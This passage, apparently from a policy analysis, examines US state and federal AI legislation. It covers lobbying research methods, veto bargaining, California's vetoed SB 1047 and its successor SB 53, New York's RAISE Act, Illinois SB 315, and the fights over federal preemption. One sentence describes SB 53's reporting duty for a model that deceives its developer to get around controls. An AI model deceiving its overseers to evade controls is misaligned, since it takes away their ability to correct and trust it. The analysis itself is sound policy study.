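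A researcher would then find that 30% of the bills with corporate opposition passed, compared with 5% of the rest. Opposition would seem to make a bill six times as likely to pass, although in this example it cut the number of serious bills that became law from 12 to 6. (All of these numbers are invented.)

Studies can also overstate lobbying's influence. Lobbyists can easily oppose a bill that the chair has already decided to ignore, then take credit with their clients when it dies. A researcher who counts such bills will wrongly conclude that opposition killed them. Hall & Evans may well have won the insurers' exemption in Colorado, but the law firm sells lobbying and so has an obvious reason to say it did.

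Counting only whether a bill passed also hides much of what lobbyists achieve. A table of outcomes would list the weakened Texas AI law as a success for the bill's supporters, even though the law spared companies most of what they might have objected to.

A sound test of lobbying's effect would compare bills that had similar chances before anyone lobbied. Legislators copy each other's bills, which makes this easier. Researchers could take MultiState's 65 bills on AI in insurance, group those with nearly the same text and check whether they did worse in states where insurers had more lobbyists. They should count the lobbyists insurers had before the bill existed, since a later count would include people hired because the bill was doing well. They would also have to adjust for each state's usual enactment rate and for which party controlled it.

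Researchers should record each organization's position and when it took that position, then compare successive versions of the bill to see which proposed amendments got in. For campaign money, they could compare legislators who faced a competitive primary with those in safe seats, before and after Leading the Future launched. If fear of the group mattered, legislators who faced a competitive primary should have sponsored fewer AI bills afterward, relative to those in safe seats.

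Detecting a drop in the enactment rate from 20% to 10% with reasonable confidence takes about 200 bills in each group, and no single subject in AI has produced that many near-identical bills. Researchers could instead study an earlier step, such as whether the committee held a markup, because more bills get that far than become law.

### A divided industry

Any such test would also need to record which side each company was on. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that advocates AI safeguards, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But in the Bores race, the network that wanted more regulation spent nearly twice as much as its rival.

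OpenAI's staff were split over Brockman's donations, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Some companies have backed bills. Anthropic endorsed California's 2025 law on frontier models, and large technology companies sat on the work group that unanimously supported Colorado's replacement law.

Anthropic has also drafted its own federal bill. It had been circulating the text confidentially in Congress when Politico published it on October 16, 2026. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would not have required the outside evaluators who test models to have a license. The government would have had to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk in order to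 block it, which may be hard to do before anything has gone wrong. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

A company can have mixed reasons for writing a bill like this. Anthropic may want federal safety rules and think only a mild version can pass. It would also benefit from rules it already meets and its competitors don't, or from a weak federal law that replaces stricter state ones. Readers can't tell from the text alone which of these reasons mattered most.

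It is similarly unclear whether companies that oppose bills are trying to save money and avoid liability or pointing out real mistakes. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, presents its own work as the latter. In the announcement of its 2026 survey of state bills, Jones grants that the proposals address legitimate concerns but warns that overly broad definitions, complex compliance requirements and expansive liability have unintended consequences. The group's members would have to pay to comply, but legislators do make such mistakes, as the conflicting employment provisions in Virginia's bill suggest.

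Not all opposition comes from companies. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had a bipartisan draft of a federal AI law under discussion. It drew opposition from civil society and labor groups as well as industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The civil society and labor groups had no compliance costs to avoid, though they can have interests of their own. A draft that both sides dislike may be bad or simply a compromise.

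Asking what an opponent would accept instead often reveals more than asking about its motives. Colorado's legislators could meet the complaint about correcting violations by allowing 60 days to fix them, and still keep duties in place. BSA's rewording is harder to defend as a correction because it would probably have fully exempted sellers of software that ranks applicants, one of the main uses that worried the act's supporters. An opponent that rejects every version of a duty objects to the duty itself, which is a legitimate position but not one that better drafting can address.

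## Vetoes and the frontier model bills

A governor can veto an AI bill that both chambers have passed, as Virginia's did with HB 2094. Most bills that reach a governor are not vetoed. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed 15.7% of the bills that reached him in 2024 (CalMatters, 2024) and 13.4% in 2025 (Stocktonia, 2025). But legislators write bills knowing that the governor could veto them, so the possibility of a veto also affects many bills that the governor signs.

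California's legislature has not overridden a veto since 1979, even though about 90% of the bills that Newsom vetoed in 2024 had passed both chambers with more than the two-thirds needed for an override. One explanation political scientists gave CalMatters is that an overridden governor may retaliate by vetoing other bills from the members who defied him. Another is that some legislators are glad to have him veto a bill they were afraid to vote against.

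### Why pass a bill that the governor may veto?

The political scientist Charles Cameron wrote the standard study of vetoes, *Veto Bargaining* (2000). *The Presidential Veto*, his later review of the research, describes the basic model as a take-it-or-leave-it offer, in which the legislature proposes a bill and the executive either accepts it or keeps the status quo.

Suppose that a bill's strictness runs from 0 (no law) to 100, and that the legislature wants 80 and the governor wants 30. The governor would sign any bill up to 60 rather than have no law, because 60 is as far from 30 as 0 is. A legislature that knows this will pass a bill at 60. The power to veto has then made the law a quarter less strict, even though the governor never used it.

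Now suppose the legislature isn't sure, and the governor's ideal may be 40, in which case he would sign a bill at 80. If a veto ended the matter for good, and a law's value to the legislature equaled its strictness, trying for 80 would make sense only with at least a 75% chance of a signature. If legislators can return a year later with a bill at 60, and the delay costs them a tenth of its value, a 23% chance is enough (80 × 0.23 + 54 × 0.77 ≈ 60). They can therefore sensibly pass a bill that they expect to lose. (All of these numbers are invented.)

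Cameron calls this process sequential veto bargaining. The legislature learns something from each veto about what the executive will accept, so the next bill is usually narrower. Congress made some concession in 80% of the vetoed bills it passed again, according to *Cameron*, adambrown.info's summary of the book. The executive can exploit this by vetoing an acceptable bill to get a better one, but there may not be a second bill. Cameron finds that Congress mostly tries again on important legislation. A veto usually ends lesser bills, because floor time is scarce.

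Legislators may also want the veto itself. In what researchers call a blame game, the majority sends the president a popular bill that he is sure to reject, so that voters will blame him for the veto. Gilmour, in *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes*, tested how common this is. He read newspaper reports on the chances of each vetoed bill at the time it passed, covering six Congresses in which the president faced a majority of the other party. Reporters had called 30 of the vetoes certain, and the president had threatened 17 more. Only 13 were in doubt. Excluding minor bills, about 60% had no reasonable chance of becoming law when Congress passed them.

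Gilmour also checked 86 important bills that became law. None had faced a "sure" veto and only one had faced a threat, so the threats were rarely bluffs. His test rules out uncertainty as the cause of most vetoes, but it doesn't prove that Congress was playing to voters. Cameron had counted only five clear blame-game vetoes between 1945 and 1992.

Veto threats also stop bills before they pass. *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress* tracks 844 federal bills that presidents threatened to veto. Of these, 186 (22%) reached the president, who signed 133. By comparison, 42% of unthreatened bills that had passed one chamber got through Congress. Part of the gap probably arises because presidents threaten bills that already have strong opponents.

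### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It was the first frontier model bill to reach a governor. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), covered a model if training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered a new version of such a model if the retraining took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

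Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and be able to shut it down promptly, which meant stopping its training and every copy the developer controlled. The developer also had to write and follow a safety plan and publish a redacted version. The plan had to describe the tests for dangerous abilities and the conditions for a shutdown.

The bill would have required developers to assess, before releasing a model, whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It would have barred release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the attorney general. Companies that rent out computing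 power would have had to identify customers who bought enough of it to train a covered model.

The attorney general could sue for damages, including punitive damages, and for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. The developer's main duty was to take "reasonable care", and a court could compare its safety plan with those of its competitors.

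### Ten amendments and three votes

California's legislature amended SB 1047 ten times, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. In June, legislators focused the bill on very large models and clarified who was liable for modified copies, according to MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*.

The largest changes came on August 15, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee released the bill from its suspense file. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, lists them. Wiener dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and perjury charges for false certifications. He replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with the reasonable-care standard. He also limited fines on developers to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk of it, and exempted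 anyone who spent less than $10 million on retraining a model.

These changes won cautious support from Anthropic (2024), which wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It described the bill as halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. Google and Meta had expressed concerns, and OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill a week before the legislature finished passing it. Several California Democrats in Congress also opposed it, and a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024) described "substantial problems" that remained after the August amendments.

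Researchers were divided over the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported it, as did Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and at least 113 current and former employees of AI companies. Yann LeCun of Meta and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it. Critics worried especially that liability would stop companies from publishing models for others to modify.

The Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1 in May. The Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the changes the next day by 30 to 9. The bill lost support in the Senate even though the changes had made it milder, perhaps because its opponents had organized in the meantime. The 48 Assembly votes were six short of the 54 needed to override a veto, whereas most of the bills that Newsom vetoed that year had passed with veto-proof majorities.

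Cameron's account, in which a legislature guesses at what the executive will accept, seems to fit this veto better than a blame game does. Newsom had not said publicly whether he would sign the bill, and a Democratic legislature had little to gain from embarrassing a Democratic governor. The explanation that some members were happy to leave the decision to Newsom also seems to fit better.

### The veto message against the text

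Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

The bill would have exempted a specialized biology model that cost $20 million to train, however dangerous it was. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have lowered the computing threshold, but the $100 million minimum training cost would have stayed, adjusted only for inflation.

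Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. That is true, but those criteria suit bills on discrimination better than bills on catastrophes. Someone planning a biological attack could get help from an ordinary chatbot, which may meet none of these criteria.

His claim that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system is only partly right. The developer's duties would have applied however people used the model, but a shop that used the model to answer customers' emails would have had no duties under the bill.

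Of Newsom's objections, the one about adaptability fits the bill's text worst. He wrote that any framework had to keep pace with the technology. The bill required the state agency to update the computing thresholds every year in light of the scientific literature, and required developers to review their safety plans annually. Newsom mentioned neither provision in his veto message.

The veto message also doesn't object to the audits, the shutdown requirement, the ban on risky releases or the liability, although these would have cost developers the most. Newsom may have had reasons that he left out, though he did point out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A tally of his 2024 veto messages by the lobbyist Chris Micheli, cited by CalMatters, attributes 30% of the vetoes to budget concerns and 27% to policy disagreements, but it can only count the reasons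 Newsom chose to give.

### The laws that followed

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that outside experts would help the state write new safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener.

The new law, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and drops the cost test. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, who must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report the results of their risk assessments when they release a model. Smaller developers above the computing threshold must report serious incidents and publish a basic report about each model. The law also protects whistleblowers, as SB 1047 would have done.

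New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 in a form much closer to SB 1047. That version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the condition that legislators amend it afterward, a New York practice known as "chapter amendments". The amendments removed the release ban, cut the fines by 90% and brought most of the act into line with California's law. Hochul got concessions like those in Newsom's second bill without a veto, so the RAISE Act is recorded as a bill that passed on the first try.

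Illinois followed with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The table compares the four bills. Most of the figures for New York and Illinois come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and the figures for SB 53's fines come from the California Senate Rules Committee's analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

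| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York, as amended | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Largely the same as SB 53 | Largely the same as SB 53 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No |
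| Ban on risky releases | Yes | No | No | No |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine on developers | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million for repeat violations |
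| Liability for harm | Duty of reasonable care, with damages | No general duty of care | No general duty of care | No general duty of care |

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect. It lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million from a developer that ignores its own safety plan, even if nobody is harmed or in imminent danger. SB 1047, after the August amendments, would have imposed no fine in that case. But for a company that spends $1 billion on training a model, $1 million is only 0.1% of the training cost, while SB 1047 would have allowed a $100 million fine for a first violation that did harm.

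SB 53 also covers fewer incidents. SB 1047 would have required a report whenever a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, a developer usually has to report only after an injury or death. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls and this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

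### What changed between the veto and the signature

SB 53 did little to address Newsom's written objections. It still covers only very large models, narrowed further by a revenue test, and doesn't consider whether a system is used in a high-risk setting. It is less adaptable than SB 1047 because a state department can only recommend new definitions, which the legislature has to enact. But it dropped the expensive duties that his veto message never mentioned. Their removal therefore explains his signature better than any change to the threshold does, and New York's amendments support the same explanation.

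The expert report probably mattered as well. Newsom's working group, led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, published it in June 2025. It recommended incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more transparency, including about the tests that developers and outsiders run before a model's release. SB 53 contains versions of all three. Li had opposed SB 1047, so her involvement made it harder to dismiss the new bill as alarmist. The report may have persuaded Newsom, or given him a respectable way to sign a bill he already found acceptable.

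Industry positions shifted only partly between SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and SB 53, which he signed. Anthropic moved from a hesitant letter on the first bill to an endorsement of the second, but the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed both.

The final Senate vote on SB 53 was 29 to 8, almost the same as on SB 1047, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. But in the Assembly, FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* lists 59 members in favor, 11 more than for SB 1047 and enough to override a veto.

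Public opinion is a weak explanation for the veto because most polls beforehand favored SB 1047. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which supports regulation, found that support rose from about 59% in July 2024 to 70% in late August. The California Chamber of Commerce found only 28% support, but its question included warnings about fines on "small startup companies" and businesses leaving the state. Newsom can't have learned much from polls that depended this much on wording.

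By 2025 the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so a law requiring them added little burden. SB 53's supporters called its requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". That helps explain why the bill passed, but it also suggests that the law changed developers' behavior less than SB 1047 would have. It does make their promises enforceable, so a company can't quietly drop its framework when a competitor gets ahead.

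Illinois's law suggests that audits were always possible to enact. By the time its legislature acted, two large states already required most of the other duties, so audits were the main new requirement, and legislators delayed them until 2028. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which outline a framework for independent audits of AI systems. Neither fact shows that he would have accepted SB 1047's audits in 2024, when no state had a frontier model law.

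Another of Wiener's bills, SB 966, on the companies that manage drug benefits for insurers, went through the same cycle. The legislature passed it by 70 to 0 and 38 to 2, but Newsom asked for more data and vetoed it the day before he vetoed SB 1047. Wiener returned with a revised bill, SB 41, which Newsom signed in October 2025. California sponsors often tailor a vetoed bill to the governor's objections and try again the next session, according to LAist. But Newsom vetoed six bills for a second time in 2025, according to Stocktonia, which notes that legislators often bring back a vetoed bill with identical wording.

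### Frontier bills that fell short, and two other vetoes

In other states, similar bills mostly failed to reach a governor. A handful of states introduced them in 2026, but by July only Illinois was about to enact one, as Brennen reported. Michigan's HB 4668, introduced in 2025, would make large developers write safety plans and hire outside auditors, and it needed to pass a Republican House and a Democratic Senate. In Massachusetts, legislators were still considering AI proposals in July. Michigan's two-year session ends in December 2026, and Massachusetts's ends in early January 2027. Any bills still pending then will lapse.

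Connecticut and Virginia enacted only parts of frontier model proposals. Connecticut adopted whistleblower protections but left out risk assessments, incident reports and audits. Early versions of Virginia's SB 384 would have licensed independent organizations to verify AI systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but the enacted version only orders a commission to study the idea.

Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed SB 7 on the same day as AB 1064, a bill on children's chatbots. SB 7 would have required employers to notify workers about automated decision systems and barred them from relying on software alone to discipline or fire someone. Newsom objected that the notice requirement was unfocused and would cover businesses that used harmless tools, and he pointed to the privacy agency's new rules on automated decisions.

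Governor Newsom called both SB 1047 and SB 7 too broad, but SB 7 would have affected far more businesses. It would have applied to any California employer that used automated systems for employment decisions, including many with no compliance staff. SB 53, Wiener's successor to SB 1047, applies in full to a few rich companies, most of which already did much of what it requires. Wiener could narrow his bill and still cover the companies he cared about most, whereas exempting small employers from SB 7 would have left their workers without its protections.

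Maine's governor vetoed a moratorium on data center development in 2026. New York's legislature passed a similar bill, which was awaiting Hochul's decision in July. Sponsors of a moratorium have fewer duties to trade away than Wiener had, since the bill's purpose is to stop construction, but they can still shorten the pause, raise the size threshold or exempt particular projects.

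## The conflict between federal and state governments over who may regulate

Congress can override state AI laws, even those already signed, by passing a federal law on the same subject. This is called preemption, and disagreement over how far it should go has held up the main AI bills in Congress. Preemption also gives state legislators a reason to hold back, because Congress or a court may undo whatever they pass.

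### A floor, a ceiling or a freeze

New York's law on frontier models gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. If Congress set a national deadline of 15 days, it could preempt only weaker state rules, which would let New York keep its 72-hour deadline, or it could preempt stricter rules as well, which would override New York's. Congress could also block state rules without setting a deadline of its own.

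| Kind of preemption | Deadline in New York | Deadline in a state with no such law |
|---|---|---|
| Federal minimum (a "floor") | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Federal maximum (a "ceiling") | 15 days | 15 days |
| Freeze with no federal rule | None | None |

Congress can specify in a law which state rules it displaces. If it doesn't, a court may still find that federal law displaces a conflicting state rule, which lawyers call implied preemption. The president can't preempt state law simply by ordering it.

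A member of Congress who wants safety duties for AI developers also has to decide how far the bill should preempt the states' own rules, and each choice loses votes. In an invented example, a bill with broad preemption would get 50 Republican and 2 Democratic votes in the Senate, one with narrow preemption 35 and 20, and one with none 12 and 40. At least 90 senators would vote for at least one of the three versions, but no version would get the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster.

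The same issue came up in the Senate talks between Cruz and Klobuchar. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators' draft would have overridden state AI laws.

### The ten-year moratorium

Republicans in Congress first tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, traces this short-lived provision, section 43201(c) of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 budget bill. It would have covered laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but not laws that made AI easier to build or use, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Laws that apply to everyone, such as those against fraud, would also have remained in force. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that the moratorium would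 have replaced the laws it blocked with "essentially nothing".

Supporters offered to shorten the moratorium to five years, but on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. The Senate was using a budget procedure that doesn't allow filibusters, so the moratorium failed because it lacked a simple majority, not because of the 60-vote rule.

Even so, fewer senators opposed preemption than the vote suggests. A group of Republican senators had proposed the moratorium, and at most one of them could have voted to keep it. Once it was certain to lose, its supporters had little to gain by voting for it.

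Republicans in Congress tried again within five months to preempt state AI laws. On November 17, House Republican leaders were reportedly considering the annual defense bill as a vehicle, according to the Center for American Progress' *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption*. Two days later, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) described Republicans circulating the language. Adding it to the defense bill as a rider would have spared them a separate vote on preemption. But the defense bill needs Democratic votes in the Senate, so its negotiators have good reason to avoid riders that might lose those votes. The final bill did not preempt state AI laws.

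### The December 2025 order

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some money from BEAD, a federal program that extends broadband to places without it. The money at risk was the part that states can spend on things other than building networks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026).

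Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, replied that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. He is right that the order can't cancel a law by itself, but it can force a state to pay lawyers to defend one, even if the state expects to win. Companies may also put off complying until the case ends.

Colorado is the clearest test so far. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over its 2024 act, and the legislature replaced the act before any court decided whether it was lawful. The lawsuits probably hurried legislators along, but they can't have started the rewrite. In October 2025, two months before Trump signed the order, Governor Polis had already convened the work group that drafted the replacement.

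The broadband threat stayed vague because the Commerce Department missed a 90-day deadline to name the state laws it considered onerous, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). The firm also concludes that the threat made Virginia's legislators hold back that session. Missing the deadline may have helped the administration, since a published list would have reassured every state that wasn't on it.

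The Federal Trade Commission has tried a different legal approach. On July 1, 2026, it voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC answered that the commission can't preempt state law.

In his order, Trump also told the White House science office to recommend a federal AI law that would preempt conflicting state laws, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. The White House published its framework on March 20, 2026, calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

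### The Great American AI Act

California Republican Jay Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill, according to Bullock. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed. She said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her. On June 4, 2026, they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which offered federal safety rules in exchange for a three-year freeze on part of state law.

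The freeze would have covered any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft defined development as what a developer does before deployment, including choosing training goals, training or fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States would have kept their laws on how people and companies use AI, along with product liability law and general laws such as those on civil rights, labor and privacy.

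*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, lists some of the state laws that the bipartisan AI draft would affect. It separates those the draft would "preempt" from those it would "federalize", meaning replace with a similar federal rule. But the draft itself makes no such distinction, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Washington Examiner reported that Illinois's SB 315 would survive, which conflicts with the account from Trahan's office.

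| State law | Likely effect of the June draft |
|---|---|
| Frontier model laws in California, New York and Illinois | Federal rules would replace them, with state attorneys general helping to enforce |
| California's AB 2013, on publishing summaries of training data | Preempted |
| California's SB 942, on watermarks in AI-generated content | Partly preempted, with voluntary standards instead |
| Texas's HB 149 and Colorado's SB 26-189 | Preempted, in Bullock's reading |
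| Idaho's law on chatbots and similar child safety laws | Unclear |
| Civil rights, privacy and product liability law | Kept |

The draft might have reached further than Trahan's office suggested because it is hard to separate development from use. Suppose a state bars companies from offering children a chatbot that discusses sex. The rule appears to govern deployment, but if a company can comply only by retraining the model, a court might decide that the state is regulating development.

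Federal law stopped states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, so California banned the sale of certain meat instead. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in *National Meat Association v. Harris* because it worked as a command to slaughterhouses. Bullock expects judges to treat the AI draft similarly, but this is uncertain because no existing preemption law uses its phrase "specifically regulating".

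### What the states would have got in return

Most of the new federal duties closely followed California's SB 53, including the published safety plans, model reports and deadlines for reporting incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The duties applied mainly to the same large developers. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

The larger addition was a requirement that each large developer hire an outside auditor, within a year of enactment and every six months after that, to check whether the developer was following the rules and whether its safety measures were good enough. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, would have licensed these auditors. Trahan's office put CAISI's current funding at $15 million a year, and the draft would have authorized $100 million.

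Illinois law already requires audits starting in 2028, but it doesn't explicitly give any agency the power to write detailed rules for them. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient. CAISI could have countered that by setting conflict-of-interest rules and revoking licenses. But under the draft, a developer that hired an auditor and opened its records might not have had to do anything if the auditor found its safety measures inadequate.

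State attorneys general could have chosen to receive the audit reports and sue developers under the federal rules. But the federal government could have taken over those cases, according to the Washington Examiner.

### Too broad for Democrats, too narrow for Republicans

Many Democrats and their allies thought the states were giving up too much. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned today's floor on state AI rules into a federal ceiling. Leaders of teachers' and flight attendants' unions gave it a "hard no". The House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment".

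Trahan answered that her plan changed state power without removing it, because states would still handle discrimination, deception and harm to consumers. That is a fair reply to critics who described the draft as a ban on all state AI laws, but it is less convincing on child safety, where Bullock couldn't tell which state laws would survive. He thought most AI safety advocates would support the bill, or at least stop opposing it, if it clearly overrode only the state rules that it replaced with federal ones.

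Republicans who had wanted the 2025 moratorium would have gotten much less from the House draft bill. Its freeze would have lasted three years instead of ten, and states could still have regulated hiring software, AI-driven pricing and most deepfakes. Large developers would also have faced new federal duties. The White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and NetChoice, a technology trade group, warned that the audits would endanger trade secrets.

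The parties were not united on this, however. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter". On June 16, more than 200 state legislators, 98 of them Republicans, wrote to Congress asking it to strip preemption from the plan, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). A Republican state legislator may want light regulation and still object to losing the power to decide.

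### The FRONTIER Act and the move to a floor

The sponsors narrowed the preemption within two months. Their FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on July 23, drops most of the June draft's other subjects and concentrates on frontier models. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, all of which the bill would regulate itself. States would keep their rules for deployers and users, their protections for minors and control of their own purchasing.

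This is close to the one-for-one trade that Bullock had asked for. Scott Peters, a California Democrat and one of the six sponsors, credited advice from researchers and civil society groups in the announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026). But the bill went to two House committees and stayed there.

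On November 19, after the election, Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which the federal bill would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. This would be a large concession for Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium. But Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, had already proposed something similar. Her March 2026 draft would preempt some state AI rules but expressly let states protect people more, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

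A federal floor would require deciding whether the state or federal law is stricter. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than the 15 days in the June draft. But the draft counted some incidents that had not yet harmed anyone, which the state laws generally don't, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. If a court compared the laws one provision at a time, developers might have to follow both New York's deadline and the federal rule on which incidents to report, leaving companies that wanted a single national rule without one.

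### Did federal pressure stop state bills?

Six months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI, they were "increasingly doing just that", according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). But by New York University's count, which Brennen reported, 29 states had enacted AI laws in 2026 by July 1, down from 39 at the same point in 2025, although the number of laws fell by only about a tenth.

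The legislative calendar explains some of the drop. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years, so only 46 legislatures were due to meet in 2026. At the 2025 rate, about 36 of them would have enacted an AI law by July. That accounts for three states of the ten-state drop, leaving seven. Some other legislatures, such as New Mexico's, also have shorter sessions in even years, and ten of the states without a new law were still in session.

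Republican-controlled states, where White House pressure against AI bills should have worked best, were only slightly less likely to have enacted an AI law than Democratic-controlled ones. Among states where one party held the governorship and both legislative chambers, about 61% of Republican states had enacted one, compared with 69% of Democratic states. The gap would have closed if two more Republican states had enacted a law.

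The broadband threat should have mattered most to states with the most money at stake. States with new AI laws did have less BEAD funding, an average of $742 million compared with $921 million for the rest. Counting California in the first group, where it has belonged since Newsom signed AI bills in September, shrinks the difference by nearly half, with averages of $780 million and $874 million. (Brennen's article assigns these last two figures to the wrong groups, as the totals show.) Neither comparison shows a clear pattern, though with 50 states only a large effect would stand out.

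Federal pressure might instead have changed which subjects states legislated on. Trump's order said federal preemption should spare state rules on child safety and data centers, and bills on both subjects did well in 2026. That year, eight states with Republican trifectas and six with Democratic ones enacted laws on companion chatbots or similar products, whereas only California and New York had done so in 2025. Brennen thinks the exemptions may have softened the order's effect but notes that both subjects would have attracted attention anyway. A better test would compare enactment rates for spared and targeted subjects before and after December 2025.

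White House pressure is also commonly blamed for the failure of Utah's HB 286 and Florida's 2026 AI bill. MultiState lists direct pressure on Republican allies in both states among the administration's main tactics. This supports the claim that the White House intervened, but doesn't establish that either bill would otherwise have passed.

Utah's regular session lasts 45 days and Florida's 60, so a bill in either state can easily run out of time. But the White House had little reason to get involved with bills that would have failed anyway, so these two probably had better chances than most. The explanation remains plausible but unproven in both cases without evidence of how many members supported each bill before the White House got involved, who then declined to schedule it, and what reason they gave.

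### The case for one national rule

A developer trains a model once and sells it in every state, so one state's rule about training affects customers in all of them. Obernolte and Trahan made uniformity one of their main arguments for the June draft, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Fifty sets of audits and reports would cost more than a single set and might not make anyone safer.

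However, the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois are so similar that this cost is still small. State rules on hiring, chatbots and pricing differ far more, but the sponsors left those areas mostly to the states. Their plan would therefore have unified laws that were already similar. It would also have kept those laws from diverging later, which may be the better argument for it.

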